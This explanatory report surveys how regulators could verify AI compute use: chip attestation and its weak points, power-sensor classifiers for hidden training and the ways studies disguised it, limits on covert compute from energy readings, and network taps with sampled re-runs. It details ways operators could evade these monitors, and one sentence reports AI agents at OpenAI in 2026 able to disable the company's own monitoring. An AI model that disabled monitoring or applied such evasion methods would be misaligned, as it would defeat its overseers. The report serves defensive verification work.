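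Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the project but could not verify everything themselves. The AMD platform was outside the scope. They lacked permission to check directly whether crashes leaked user data, so they watched over a shared screen as Google triggered crashes. They could not feasibly check Google's statement that only three of its programs handle raw user data. They noted that only Google and auditors it admits could verify whether anyone had compromised the system. Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release.

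### When the signature is the operator's own word

An operator might declare that 10,000 accelerators ran only an approved model in March, and provide a valid attestation from each one. If Nvidia made the chips, a false report would require a leaked key, a security flaw or Nvidia's help. But an operator that made the chips itself controls the certificates. Gloria Z points out that anyone who has access to a chip's key, or can certify a new one, could in principle produce a valid report about any software without having the chip. The attestations from an operator's own chips therefore add no independent evidence to its declaration.

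The statement still has some value to a regulator. In Google's design, separate procedures govern Borg Prime, Keystore and the TPU hardware, so that no single employee can subvert any of them. A false attestation would therefore probably require several people to cooperate, any of whom might disclose it. Because it would also be specific and dated, the operator would have trouble passing it off as a misunderstanding if power-meter readings or an employee's documents later contradicted it.

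Attestation can expose honest mistakes too. If every machine had regularly reported what it had loaded, OpenAI might have been quicker to find the model it overlooked in July 2026. This check works even when the operator makes its own chips, because an operator looking for its own mistakes wants accurate reports.

### Who else has a part in the system

Other private AI services divide the work differently. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service, introduced in 2024, that runs AI models for iPhones and Macs on Apple's own chips in its own data centres. In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, as Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), WhatsApp's Private Processing summarises messages with a model that Meta runs on AMD and Nvidia hardware. NCC Group (2025), which also audited that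 service, lists the outside companies that run parts of it.

| Service | Operator | Who makes the processors | Other outside parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Cloud Compute, original version | Apple | Apple | A relay company, and an observer who monitors checks on new servers |
| Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Apple for the software, Google for the machines | Intel and Nvidia, with a Google security chip | Researchers who inspect the published software |
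| Private AI Compute | Google | Google and AMD | Cloudflare and Fastly, which run relays |
| WhatsApp Private Processing | Meta | AMD and Nvidia | Cloudflare, which keeps the software log, and Fastly, which runs the relay |

The relays protect users' identities, but a verifier would learn little from them about what the machines are doing. The software logs are more useful. Apple records a measurement of every production release in a public log, and nobody can remove an entry without detection. An Apple device encrypts its request only for machines whose attested measurements match a logged release. Apple therefore can't give one user, or one inspector, a special version of the software without either logging it or falsifying an attestation, though on Apple's own chips, Apple's hardware signs the attestation.

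A log may also list software that nobody outside has seen. Apple commits to publishing each release within 90 days of logging it, so an entry may at first be only a fingerprint. Google publishes fingerprints of its programs before they handle any requests. An outsider can tell from a fingerprint that a program has changed, but not what it does. Anderson and colleagues also found that Google's instructions for auditors did not explain how to check that the right keys had endorsed the software, so an auditor who followed the instructions would have accepted an endorsement from any key. An outside company, Cloudflare, keeps WhatsApp's log, so Meta can't quietly rewrite its history, but Cloudflare can record only what Meta submits.

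### Published code and repeatable builds

Apple publishes the complete machine code for each software release, along with the source code of some security-critical parts. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can run a release in a simulated server on a Mac and modify it to see how it behaves. This lets people Apple did not choose look for hidden functions. They may still miss a flaw in such a large program, and the simulation does not include the real server's hardware.

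Source code is easier to examine than machine code, but an outsider needs to know that the running program came from it. A reproducible build makes this possible to check, because anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical program, and so an identical hash. Gloria Z reports that full reproducibility is still unusual, because builds often pick up small differences from the machine that made them. Many developers instead use a build service such as GitHub Actions, which signs a record of what it built, but outsiders must then trust another company. AI developers also keep much of their software secret, so perhaps only an approved auditor could repeat the build.

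A perfect build record would prove that a given hash corresponds to particular source code, but the verifier would still have to rely on the chip's attestation to know that this code is running in the data centre.

### Moving the root of trust

The most direct remedy is to take at least some control of the root of trust away from the operator. An outside body could generate the keys, or hold the key that certifies them, so the operator could not certify a fictitious chip by itself. The verifier would have to trust that body and whoever puts the keys into the chips, and would also need to know that the manufacturer had kept no copies of the keys.

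Apple lets a third-party observer monitor the checks that its servers pass before they receive certificates. The observer can confirm that staff followed the procedure, but can't tell by watching a server arrive whether its chip was designed to report accurately. A chip's identity could also come from a physically unclonable function, which derives it from tiny variations in the silicon that nobody can copy, so no one would need to install a key. Someone besides the operator would still also have to keep a record of which identities belong to genuine chips.

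Apple's arrangement with Google goes further by basing attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for components that could leak user data if compromised. A false report about one of those components would normally require failures at two companies. Apple also keeps a permanent list of all the Google hardware in the service. Apple was still phasing in the full protections during the summer of 2026, and a foreign government might doubt that the vendors are independent, since Apple, Google, Intel and Nvidia are all American.

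Open hardware designs address a separate doubt about whether the root of trust does what its maker claims. The OpenTitan and Caliptra projects publish designs for security hardware, and Gloria Z notes that some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks. Outsiders can study such a design for mistakes and hidden functions, but they can't easily confirm that a finished chip matches it, because manufacturing remains opaque. An open security block inside a TPU would also leave the rest of the TPU closed, including the circuits that run the model.

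### An operator with a screwdriver

Designers of TEEs have mainly tried to stop software attacks, such as an administrator's attempt to read a customer's memory. But a verifier faces an operator that owns the building and can open the machines. Gloria Z considers some physical methods of extracting keys relatively easy for a state that wants to evade a treaty. Once someone else has a chip's key, its signatures mean little, even if the chip is genuine and its certificate is valid.

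Researchers have also broken these protections without touching the hardware. The Foreshadow attack exposed protected memory, and Plundervolt leaked secret keys. Such flaws can often be patched, so attestation reports include the firmware version, and a verifier should reject reports from versions with known flaws. The reports won't show whether an operator that delays updates is careless or wants to keep the flaw.

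To guard against physical attacks, Apple photographs the components of each server in high resolution, seals the case with a tamper switch, and has several teams compare records when the server arrives. It also prevents its systems from directing a particular user's requests to a particular machine, so an attacker who breaks into one server can't choose whose data to steal. These measures protect users from thieves and bribed technicians, but they give a verifier less protection against Apple, because Apple employs most of the people who carry them out.

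The remedy is to send outside inspectors to the site, where they could seal the machines, install cameras and remove randomly chosen chips for examination. The operator would lose some of the convenience that makes attestation attractive, since a signed report is supposed to let a verifier check a machine remotely.

### Settings that the measurement leaves out

An attestation can be accurate and still omit something important. For example, an approved program might record every request when a setting is on and nothing when it is off. If the setting is in a file that the machine doesn't measure, the attestation will be identical in both cases. The operator could then turn off recording without breaking any cryptography, or an engineer could do it by accident.

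This happened in a commercial product, though the auditors caught it before launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that every unmeasured input and missing check can become a vulnerability. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from the audit, eight of them high severity. One of the eight was that attestations had no guarantee of freshness, which the random number in step 2 normally provides. NCC Group's audit brought the total to 49, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. That total overstates the problems, since 12 of Trail of Bits' items were only informational and Meta patched the vulnerabilities that had undermined users' privacy. The problems occurred even though the root of trust was independent of Meta, since AMD and Nvidia had made the chips.

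Google may have had a similar gap. Anderson and colleagues could not tell whether some of Google's programs used security settings from files that its software log did not cover, and they recommended adding those files to the log.

A flaw in the operating system might also let someone replace a program or change a setting after startup, when the measurement is already complete. Tinfoil, which sells private AI services, reduces this risk with a small program that runs first, enforces a measured configuration file, collects the accelerators' attestations and adds the results to the signed report. Someone verifying AI models would also need the report to cover the weights, and a poorly designed hash could give two quite different models the same value.

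### The virtual machine next door

Gloria Z calls the difference between attesting one virtual machine and monitoring a whole chip "the gaping hole in this plan". An operator can run the approved model in one virtual machine and something undeclared in another on the same hardware. The approved machine can't detect the other, because the purpose of a TEE is isolation. Its attestation would therefore be true even though the operator's declaration was incomplete.

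A verifier could narrow this gap by measuring the hypervisor, the software that creates the virtual machines. Apple treats the hypervisor as part of what it must make public, even on Google's hardware. Apple and Google wrote it as open-source software so that outsiders could inspect it (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*). If the hypervisor is attested and can be shown to start only approved virtual machines, a false neighbour becomes much harder to hide.

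That would still cover only machines enrolled in the scheme. Apple's hardware list contains the Google servers that belong to Private Cloud Compute, which are the only ones a user has reason to care about. A regulator that wants to enforce a limit on training would need a list of every chip the operator has, including those outside the scheme.

The verifier would also have to measure how much work each chip did. Processors have internal counters that could help, but CounterSEVeillance found that they can reveal secrets from inside a TEE. The more precisely a verifier measures the computation, the more it may learn about a customer's data or a developer's methods.

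### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and colleagues propose a second processor that would issue receipts for an AI chip's work. In their design, which the British research agency ARIA commissioned, it sits between the AI chip and everything else. It can read all the data and instructions that go in or out, and some of the chip's internal state. Because it monitors the whole chip and not a single virtual machine, an undeclared virtual machine on the same chip could not run unobserved. If someone tampered with the sealed case, the hardware would erase its secret keys. It could also disable the AI chip permanently by blowing tiny fuses.

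The second processor would need regular updates, for example every three months, and could block the chip if the chip's owner did not install them. This would stop operators from keeping old, vulnerable firmware. Petrie and colleagues leave open who should control the processor's rules, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a group of states.

No company can install such a system today. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that the key components could be ready "in the coming years", though early versions might be less secure. They called for a concerted research effort to start as soon as possible, and hoped that commercial demand for secure models and US export controls would help pay for it. The pending Chip Security Act, however, concerns the location of chips rather than what they compute.

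The scheme would require the accelerator's designer to fit its product into the sealed case and give the second processor access to the chip. Another party would have to design that processor openly, and factories would have to make it under supervision that every side accepted. For a TPU, the accelerator's designer is Google, the company the scheme is meant to check, so the scheme could not start unless Google agreed or a law compelled it to take part. Even then, the chips already in Google's data centres would not have the new hardware, and replacing them would take years.

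### Can privacy products become verification tools?

Gloria Z argues that regulators should build on commercial products because companies already have reasons to pay for them. Customers want private AI services, and companies that sell them must solve many of a verifier's problems, such as linking published code to a running machine. An auditor could ask for an attestation much as a phone does before it sends a request. Regulators might then only need to add requirements to a working system, which is easier than persuading companies to install an unfamiliar one.

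The software inside the TEE could also do some of the monitoring. It could pass every request through a safety filter, record how much computation it used and add a summary to a tamper-evident log. Neither the operator nor the auditor would need to read users' conversations. These records would be important because today's private services deliberately keep so few that a regulator who later asked what a model had been doing might find almost nothing to examine. Apple's servers, for example, have no general-purpose logging and delete a user's data after they respond.

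Customers will not pay for everything a regulator needs. Users want to know that nobody reads their messages, but they gain nothing from an account of the operator's other chips. Gloria Z concedes that a company has little to gain from making its product secure against a hostile state. All the services in the table run finished models to answer individual users, but a developer that trains a model for itself has no customer asking for an attestation.

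Rival states have a more basic objection to hardware attestation, because one side will always have more influence over where a chip is designed and made, and the other would have to prove that the chip contains no hidden function. Inspectors can take apart a sample of chips, but a modern processor has billions of components and a flaw might be in only a few machines. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* sets out to avoid any processor that both sides have to trust, by having each side use its own equipment and compare its results with the other's. If this can work at the scale of a data centre, a treaty should not depend on TEEs, although they could still protect each side's secrets from ordinary thieves.

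A domestic regulator has less reason to reject shared processors. It may be willing to trust a chip company that has no stake in the operator's declaration, and it can punish that company for lying. It could require a closed operator to add a second company's security chip to its machines and publish the software that manages those machines. Apple and Google have agreed to something similar, so a large company can do this. But Apple was a major customer that did not want to rely on Google's assurances alone. When Google trains its own model on its own TPUs, no customer can insist on a second root of trust, so the regulator would have to.

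## Power and current sensors the operator does not control

An AI chip draws current whenever it computes, and the current varies with the work. A verifier can clamp a probe around the power cable and record the variations without relying on any key or program inside the chip. Unlike hardware attestation, this measurement is independent even when the operator designed the chip. It is hard, however, to work out from the current what the chip was doing.

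A verifier might want to know what kind of work the chip did, such as training a model, or how much computation it performed. Experiments in 2026 gave encouraging results for identifying the kind of work and much weaker results for measuring the amount.

### A clamp on the cable and a counter on the chip

Nvidia's chips already measure their own power use. Software on the server can request the latest reading, along with temperature, clock speed, memory in use and several other figures, together called on-chip telemetry. Collecting it costs almost nothing because nobody has to install equipment.

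The sensor readings reach the verifier through software that the operator controls. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) warn in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that this software could report figures the chip never measured. An operator that makes its own chips also designs the sensor and writes the firmware that reads it.

The built-in readings can be imprecise too. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), Nvidia's GPUs update their power readings only about ten times a second, and the vendors' software typically returns averages. *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) describes an earlier comparison in which the energy figures from a GPU's own sensor differed from an external meter's by as much as 73 per cent. Part of that gap may be because the meter measured the whole computer.

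Gargiulo and Kulp used a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop that fits around a cable and senses the magnetic field of the current inside. Their coil took about ten million readings a second. Changing the software on the chip may change the current, but it can't change how the coil measures it.

The verifier still needs the operator's permission to enter the building and fit the coil, and then has to protect the coil from tampering. Inspectors would also have to check that the cable supplies the right chip and carries all its power. In the experiment by Kimpson described below, the probe missed the current that the GPU drew through its slot in the server.

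These coils respond only to changes in current, so they can record the pattern of a chip's activity but not its total energy use. A verifier who wants to know how much computation took place needs a different meter.

### Recognising training from one cable

In each training step, the model processes some examples, calculates how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. During inference it only processes its input. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the update makes training stand out most, because the chip spends that time moving data in and out of memory, which changes the pattern of the current.

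They recorded a single Nvidia H200 running 17 publicly available language models, each with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Each model performed inference and three forms of training, ten times each. They also recorded 25 other activities, including idling, for a total of 930 five-second recordings.

Gargiulo and Kulp used these recordings to build a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to identify whether a recording showed training, inference or something other than AI. In each test, they withheld every recording of certain models while the classifier was learning, then tested it on those models. It was right 97 per cent of the time. A classifier that labelled every recording "training" would have been right 55 per cent of the time, because 510 of the 930 recordings showed training.

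The result barely changed when the researchers kept only one reading in 256, so a slower and cheaper sensor might be enough. But they had made sure that every training recording included at least one complete weight update, the easiest part of training to recognise. A verifier could not be sure that every five-second recording of current would include one.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four different ways. They let the classifier learn from three disguises at a time and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent under the other, depending on the model. An extra rule raised that to at least 98 per cent, but the researchers wrote it with this disguise in mind, so the higher figure is weak evidence that the classifier would catch a disguise nobody had anticipated. The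 disguises also reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent.

### On-chip readings from nine kinds of GPU

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested the chips' own readings on a wider range of hardware. They collected nine readings a second from nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, a large data-centre chip. Their 1,404 runs took about 117 GPU-hours and included training, inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

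Their classifier only had to decide whether a GPU was training a model, and it was right about 98.2 per cent of the time. To test it on unfamiliar hardware, they left one type of GPU out of its training data and then tested it on that type. It was right at least 99.4 per cent of the time when the work was undisguised. A verifier might therefore be able to use one classifier for several generations of Nvidia chips.

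Over five rounds, the researchers alternated between inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to recognise them. In the last round, the simulated evader could study how the classifier worked, and detection fell as low as 6 per cent for some of the disguised work. After retraining on other disguises from that round, the classifier detected 43 to 87 per cent of the work under a disguise it had not been trained on, and all of that work after training on examples of the same disguise.

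In the experiment, the researchers knew which runs contained hidden training, so they could give the classifier correct labels. A real verifier that missed a new way of hiding training would have no labelled example of it and might never discover the mistake.

The classifier also flagged about 3 per cent of the windows that contained no training. If a verifier checked every 30 seconds, that rate would produce around 88 false alarms per chip per day, or 880,000 across 10,000 chips. The verifier could make the classifier less sensitive or wait for several alarms in a row, but would then miss more short periods of training.

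All these results depend on readings that have not been falsified. Rahman and Tajdari say a working system would need tamper-resistant counters, signed reports and protected monitoring software. When a developer rents chips from a cloud company, the cloud company could supply these protections and use the classifier to check its customer. In a closed stack, the operator would have to build the protections against itself. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores whether a verifier could infer how a GPU is being used without trusting its built-in counters.

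### Comparing the current with permitted work

Both classifiers had to learn what training looks like. Kimpson instead recorded the current during permitted work, then looked for current that did not resemble those recordings. A verifier using this method needs no examples of forbidden work to build the monitor. An operator disguising forbidden work must also make it resemble the particular work it declared, which is harder than making it not look like training.

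Kimpson made 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million parameters. The permitted activities were reading prompts, generating text and idling. The monitor scored how unusual each five-second window was and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows passed a threshold.

The main test used one day of the recordings, which contained 188 complete episodes of training hidden among permitted inference. The episodes lasted from about five seconds to four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, though in 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began. For episodes that set off a new alarm, the median delay was 3 seconds.

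The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for most of that time. The test day included less than half an hour of permitted text generation. The monitor raised no false alarms in that period, but it was so short that the true rate during text generation could still be as high as about six an hour.

| Study | Source of readings | Hardware | Sample | Main result | Weakest result on disguised work |
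|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on the power cable | One H200 | 930 recordings, plus 680 of disguised training | 97 per cent accuracy on unfamiliar models | 48–88 per cent, before an extra rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | The chip's own counters | Nine types of Nvidia GPU | 1,404 runs | About 98 per cent accuracy | 43–87 per cent |
| Kimpson | Probe on the power cable | One H200 | 23.4 hours | All 188 hidden episodes detected | At least 99.9 per cent of windows |

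The three studies used different disguises, so the last column does not show that Kimpson's method is the best. Kimpson did not test the type of disguise that caused both classifiers the most trouble.

He tried Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on his own recordings. The version built without examples of disguised training completely missed one hidden run. The version built with them caught that run but also classified every recording of the model reading prompts as training. His recordings and theirs came from the same model of GPU and the same kind of probe, though the AI models and recording speeds differed. A high score in one laboratory may therefore not carry over to another, let alone to a data centre.

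Unlike a classifier's alarm, Kimpson's shows only that the current did not match the declared work, not that the operator was training a model. In the test, ordinary non-AI programs set it off almost continuously. An operator might also set it off by installing a new model and forgetting to declare it, so an inspector would have to investigate before accusing anyone.

### When the reference recordings are wrong

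The monitor can only be as good as its recordings of permitted work, which come from the operator's own chip. One set trains the monitor to recognize normal current, and a second determines how unusual the current must be to count as suspicious.

If both sets omit a permitted activity, the monitor raises so many false alarms that a verifier would soon notice. In one of Kimpson's tests, the recordings did not include idling, and the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle.

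Contaminated recordings are more dangerous because the failure raises no alarm. Hidden training in the recordings can make the monitor classify training as normal and can also push its threshold too high. Kimpson produced a similar failure without any dishonesty. When the second set of recordings included idling but the first did not, the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

A verifier can check for this by running some known training and seeing whether the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of Kimpson's known training, while the one that had missed every episode flagged only 0.17 per cent. This check is not conclusive. A partly contaminated monitor can flag plain training and still miss a hidden run, so the test training has to resemble what an operator might hide.

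Kimpson recommends that verifiers watch the recordings being made and spread them over several days. A reference recorded in a single session wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same permitted activity on other days. But watching doesn't fully solve the problem. To know that a recording contains only permitted work, the verifier needs some other way of knowing what the chip was doing, which is what the sensor was supposed to provide.

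The verifier could avoid relying on the operator by making the recordings on its own chips. That is practical for an Nvidia GPU, which anyone with enough money can buy. If the operator designed the chip and keeps it for its own use, the verifier would have to ask the operator for one.

### One meter for a whole building

Putting a probe on every chip would be a large undertaking. Kimpson's probe produced about 200,000 readings a second. At two bytes per reading, 10,000 such probes would generate roughly 345 terabytes a day, although equipment at the site could process the data and discard most of it.

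A single meter on the building's power supply would be much simpler. Kimpson and colleagues simulated this arrangement and looked for the power pattern of a large training run. About once a second, thousands of chips finish a round of calculations, exchange their results and start again. They use less power during the exchange, so the building's power use rises and falls with each round. A meter could detect this pattern by taking at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

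When the simulated operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected it in at least 96 per cent of five-minute observations, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. In small training experiments, the two strongest ways of disguising the rhythm required 93 and 267 per cent more computation to reach the same result. Even the smaller increase would make a run on the same chips take nearly twice as long, which would give the verifier more time to find it.

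Nobody has tested the method on the power supply of a real AI data centre. Because facility measurements are proprietary, Kimpson and colleagues had to devise their own model of how inference uses power. Some kinds of inference also use power in a regular rhythm, particularly when a company processes a large batch of requests at once, so an honest operator could set off false alarms.

The meter's position also matters. Data centres may install energy storage to protect the grid from sudden changes in demand, and this storage could smooth out the rhythm in power draw that a meter at the entrance would otherwise record. The verifier would then need a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself.

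A company may object that the sensors expose its secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp mention research that recovered the design of neural networks, and even their weights, from physical signals. A meter that takes a few readings a second from a whole building would presumably reveal far less than a fast probe on one chip, but it would give the verifier less evidence about what each chip was doing.

### How much computation a power reading can exclude

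To enforce a limit on the size of a training run, the verifier needs to know how much computation took place, as well as recognise that it was training. Total energy use seems like an obvious guide to the amount of computation, since every operation uses some energy.

The energy a chip uses per operation depends on the format in which it stores numbers, the values of those numbers, where it keeps them and its voltage. Two jobs with very different amounts of computation can therefore use the same total energy, which makes it harder to estimate computation from energy use.

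Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, express the resulting uncertainty as β (beta). This is the largest amount of hidden computation that a power reading cannot rule out, as a fraction of the most the chip could have performed in the declared number format. If β is 0.1, an operator could have hidden work equal to a tenth of that maximum without the power reading looking suspicious.

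Hidden work has to fit within two limits, and β is the smaller of them:

energy limit = (*h* × *d* + *e*) ÷ *c*

capacity limit = (1 − *h*) × *γ*

The terms are:

- *h* is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses.
- *d* is the gap between the highest and lowest energy that the declared work could need per operation.
- *e* is the uncertainty in overhead energy, such as the power an idle chip draws, divided by the number of operations the chip could perform in the period.
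- *c* is the lowest energy that a hidden operation could need.
- *γ* (gamma) is the chip's peak speed on the hidden work divided by its peak speed on the declared work. It differs from 1 if the two use different number formats.

The energy limit is the energy the verifier can't account for, divided by the energy each hidden operation uses. It grows as the declared work grows, because the verifier is less certain how much energy a larger job should have used. The capacity limit shrinks at the same time, because a busier chip has less time for anything else. The worst case is where the two limits are equal.

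Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on Nvidia A100 GPUs. In picojoules, or trillionths of a joule, *d* was 1.09, *e* works out at about 0.132, and *c* was 0.51. The chip's peak speed in the fastest format was twice its speed in the declared one, so *γ* was 2. The worst case occurs when the declared work uses about 42 per cent of capacity:

energy limit = (0.42 × 1.09 + 0.132) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 1.16

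capacity limit = (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

So β is 1.16, which means the meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's declared capacity. β can exceed 1 because the hidden work might use a number format that the chip processes faster.

This upper limit is cautious because it assumes that the declared work, the hidden work and the overhead are all as favourable to the operator as possible at the same time, which may be impossible on a real chip. To find out how much an operator could hide in practice, the researchers compared two real runs with matching energy use. One did only the declared work, and the other did additional computation equal to 41 per cent of the chip's capacity. The most computation an operator could hide from the meter on an A100 in these conditions is therefore somewhere between 0.41 and 1.16.

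### From 1.16 to 0.059

The figure of 1.16 already assumes that the meter is perfect and that the declared work took place in the declared number format. More information about the chip can reduce the uncertainty further. Each row of the table adds one assumption to those in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy and the format of the declared work | 1.16 | A meter, plus a separate check of the declared work |
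| How much energy the declared work needs | 0.34 | Re-running the work, with the chip's clock speed known |
| Hidden operations need at least as much energy as those in two AI workloads the researchers tested | 0.071 | An assumption about what the operator would hide |
| The chip was in active use throughout, never cold | 0.059 | An assumption about the chip's state |

The second row depends on knowing the clock speed, because clock speed is linked to voltage, which affects how much energy each operation uses. Without a clock reading, re-running the work leaves β at about 1. Kimpson and colleagues note that nobody has a deployable way to get a trustworthy one. They suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock's radio emissions, but they have not tested this.

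The largest improvement after that comes from assuming that real hidden work needs more energy than the lowest-energy operations measured on the A100. This is reasonable because those operations were multiplications by zero, which compute nothing useful. But Kimpson and colleagues tested only two configurations of one part of a language model, and they do not claim that all useful work needs as much energy as those two did.

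The fleet in the earlier compute-accounting example has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. With β at 0.059, the meter could miss 5.9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second across that fleet. If each operation counts as one FLOP, hidden work at that rate would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 days. With β at 1.16, it would take about one day. A fleet of the slower A100s that the researchers measured would take about 63 days with β at 0.059.

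The illustration multiplies a result for one chip by 10,000. Kimpson and colleagues have no formula for a whole data centre, where an operator could distribute the declared work among the chips in many ways. They took their energy readings from the A100's own counter. A meter on the power supply would also measure energy lost in cables and cooling, which would add to the uncertainty.

### Why the results look contradictory

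The monitor that finds every hidden episode uses the pattern of the current over time, while β uses only the total energy. Training has a recognisable pattern because the chip has to repeat the same steps and update the model's weights, but very different patterns can add up to the same total. A power meter might therefore miss more than a chip's entire declared capacity when only the total is used.

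The studies also make different assumptions about the operator. β allows for any combination of work within the measured range, however impractical, so it sets an outer limit on what an operator could hide. The detection rates come from a limited set of disguises that the researchers tried, so they can't guarantee how the detectors would perform against a better one.

Which result matters more depends on the rule. If an operator has declared that a building runs only inference, a sensor that detects any training there could be enough to start an investigation. If the rule allows training up to 10²⁶ FLOP, detecting training doesn't help the verifier, who would need to know the size of the run. That size is hard to estimate from power measurements alone.

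Estimates of compute use based on a power meter would have a wide margin of error unless the verifier also had the extra information in the table. The meter could still show that chips were running when the operator claimed they were idle. Sensor readings could also help inspectors decide which machines to examine more closely.

Neither kind of result helps much in detecting undeclared inference. None of the three detection studies tested whether a sensor could distinguish one language model's inference from another's. An operator might declare a customer chatbot but also run an internal model on some of the same chips, and the current might look much the same.

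### Custom chips, clusters and operators who adapt

Every measurement in these studies came from Nvidia GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari's results across nine GPU types are encouraging, but those types share much of their design. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips may have different patterns, and the energy figures behind β would have to be measured again for each.

The experiments were also small compared with the systems a verifier would monitor. The largest systems Rahman and Tajdari tested were servers with eight GPUs, where they detected at least 99.6 per cent of the disguised training they spread across several chips. That suggests large runs may be easier to recognise, because the chips have to exchange data. But a data centre contains thousands of such servers, often doing different jobs at once. Kimpson did not test one probe on several GPUs, or study how the number of reference recordings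 would grow if an operator declared hundreds of models.

Only Rahman and Tajdari let a simulated operator study the classifier and adapt to it, and their detection rates fell furthest in that test. Kimpson's disguises did not adapt to his monitor. A company with its own chip designers and months to prepare could probably find weaknesses that these researchers did not look for, though a successful disguise might slow its training too much to be worthwhile.

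In a closed stack, the operator also knows much more about the chip than the verifier does, including how much energy each type of operation uses and how power changes with clock speed. The operator may be the only source of chips for checking these figures. To calibrate its sensors, a regulator might have to require the operator to hand over a random sample of working chips, with enough documentation and software to run them in a laboratory the operator does not control.

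## Recording network traffic and re-running sampled work

A power sensor may show that a chip is running a language model, but probably not which model or for whom. The data passing in and out of the machine would reveal both. An operator won't hand over that data because it contains customers' conversations and trade secrets, so researchers have designed systems in which the operator keeps the data but can't alter it later without being caught.

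The most complete of these designs is Cankaya's working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, which describes how two rival states could check each other's data centres without trusting each other's chips. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety organisation, and published the draft to invite corrections. In the design, network taps copy the traffic on data links and turn it into commitments, or hashes. The verifier receives only these commitments, and can later pick some at random and have a sealed facility re-run the work behind them.

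### One request, from the cable to the verdict

Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks an internal model to fix a piece of code.

1. The request travels over a network link into a group of servers, and the answer comes back over the same link. A tap copies both, along with everything else on the link.
2. The tap calculates a hash for each batch of data packets. It doesn't know what the packets contain or where one message ends and the next begins.
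3. The hashes leave through an optical fibre that splits in two, so the operator and the verifier receive the same signal. The operator hashes its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap has sent nothing else.
4. The operator stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list that says which hashes belong to which job.
5. Weeks later, the verifier picks hashes at random, including those that cover this request, and sends the list to a sealed facility on the operator's site.
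6. The operator supplies the stored traffic and whatever the facility needs to repeat the calculation: the model's weights, the software versions, the type of chip and how many requests the chip was handling at once.
7. At least three separate computers check the traffic against the hashes and run the model again. The operator trusts one of them, the verifier another and a third party the last.
8. Each computer checks whether the work obeyed the rules, for example whether the model was on an approved list.
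9. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, the facility releases a very short answer, such as the list of hashes it checked.

An operator that can't produce data matching a hash fails the challenge. A re-run that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because either a false declaration or a technical fault could have caused it. If the three computers disagree, nothing leaves the facility and both sides investigate.

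The two sides need to trust only simple optical parts, such as a splitter made by fusing glass fibres together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. They also need guards, cameras and regular inspections to make sure nobody has moved a cable or bypassed a tap. This makes the system expensive to staff, but no step relies on a secret key inside the operator's chips.

The commitments would also help when AI agents could disable the company's own monitoring, as some could at OpenAI in 2026. An agent might delete the stored traffic, but it couldn't change hashes the verifier already had, and the verifier would find the data missing at the next challenge.

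### What the fingerprinting paper built

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya et al.) gives a more detailed design for the tap. The device would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world. Besides hashing the traffic, it would overwrite unused parts of each packet and send packets out on a fixed schedule, because an operator could otherwise hide messages in the unused parts or the timing. The schedule would delay traffic by 10 to 100 milliseconds, which someone reading a chatbot's answer would hardly notice.

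The researchers have not built the device. Their Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,600 times as much. They have good reason to think that hardware could close this gap, since other engineers have built packet-rewriting devices that run at 100 gigabits per second. Commercial taps are common in finance. According to Cankaya, the Frankfurt stock exchange's operator used 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Unlike stock exchanges, however, users of a tap that monitors AI would have to assume that a hostile government made it.

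Storage looks affordable. The paper considers 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, and assumes that each token leaves in its own 200-byte message:

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 gigabytes per second

Over a year that comes to about 1,260 petabytes, which would fill 45,000 large hard drives. At early-2026 prices the drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. The verifier would need up to 200 petabytes to store the hashes. These figures are deliberately pessimistic, and putting several tokens in each message would greatly reduce them.

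If a message contained only one token, the verifier could identify it by hashing every possible token and seeing which result matched. To protect privacy, the paper suggests sending about ten tokens at a time or hashing many packets together.

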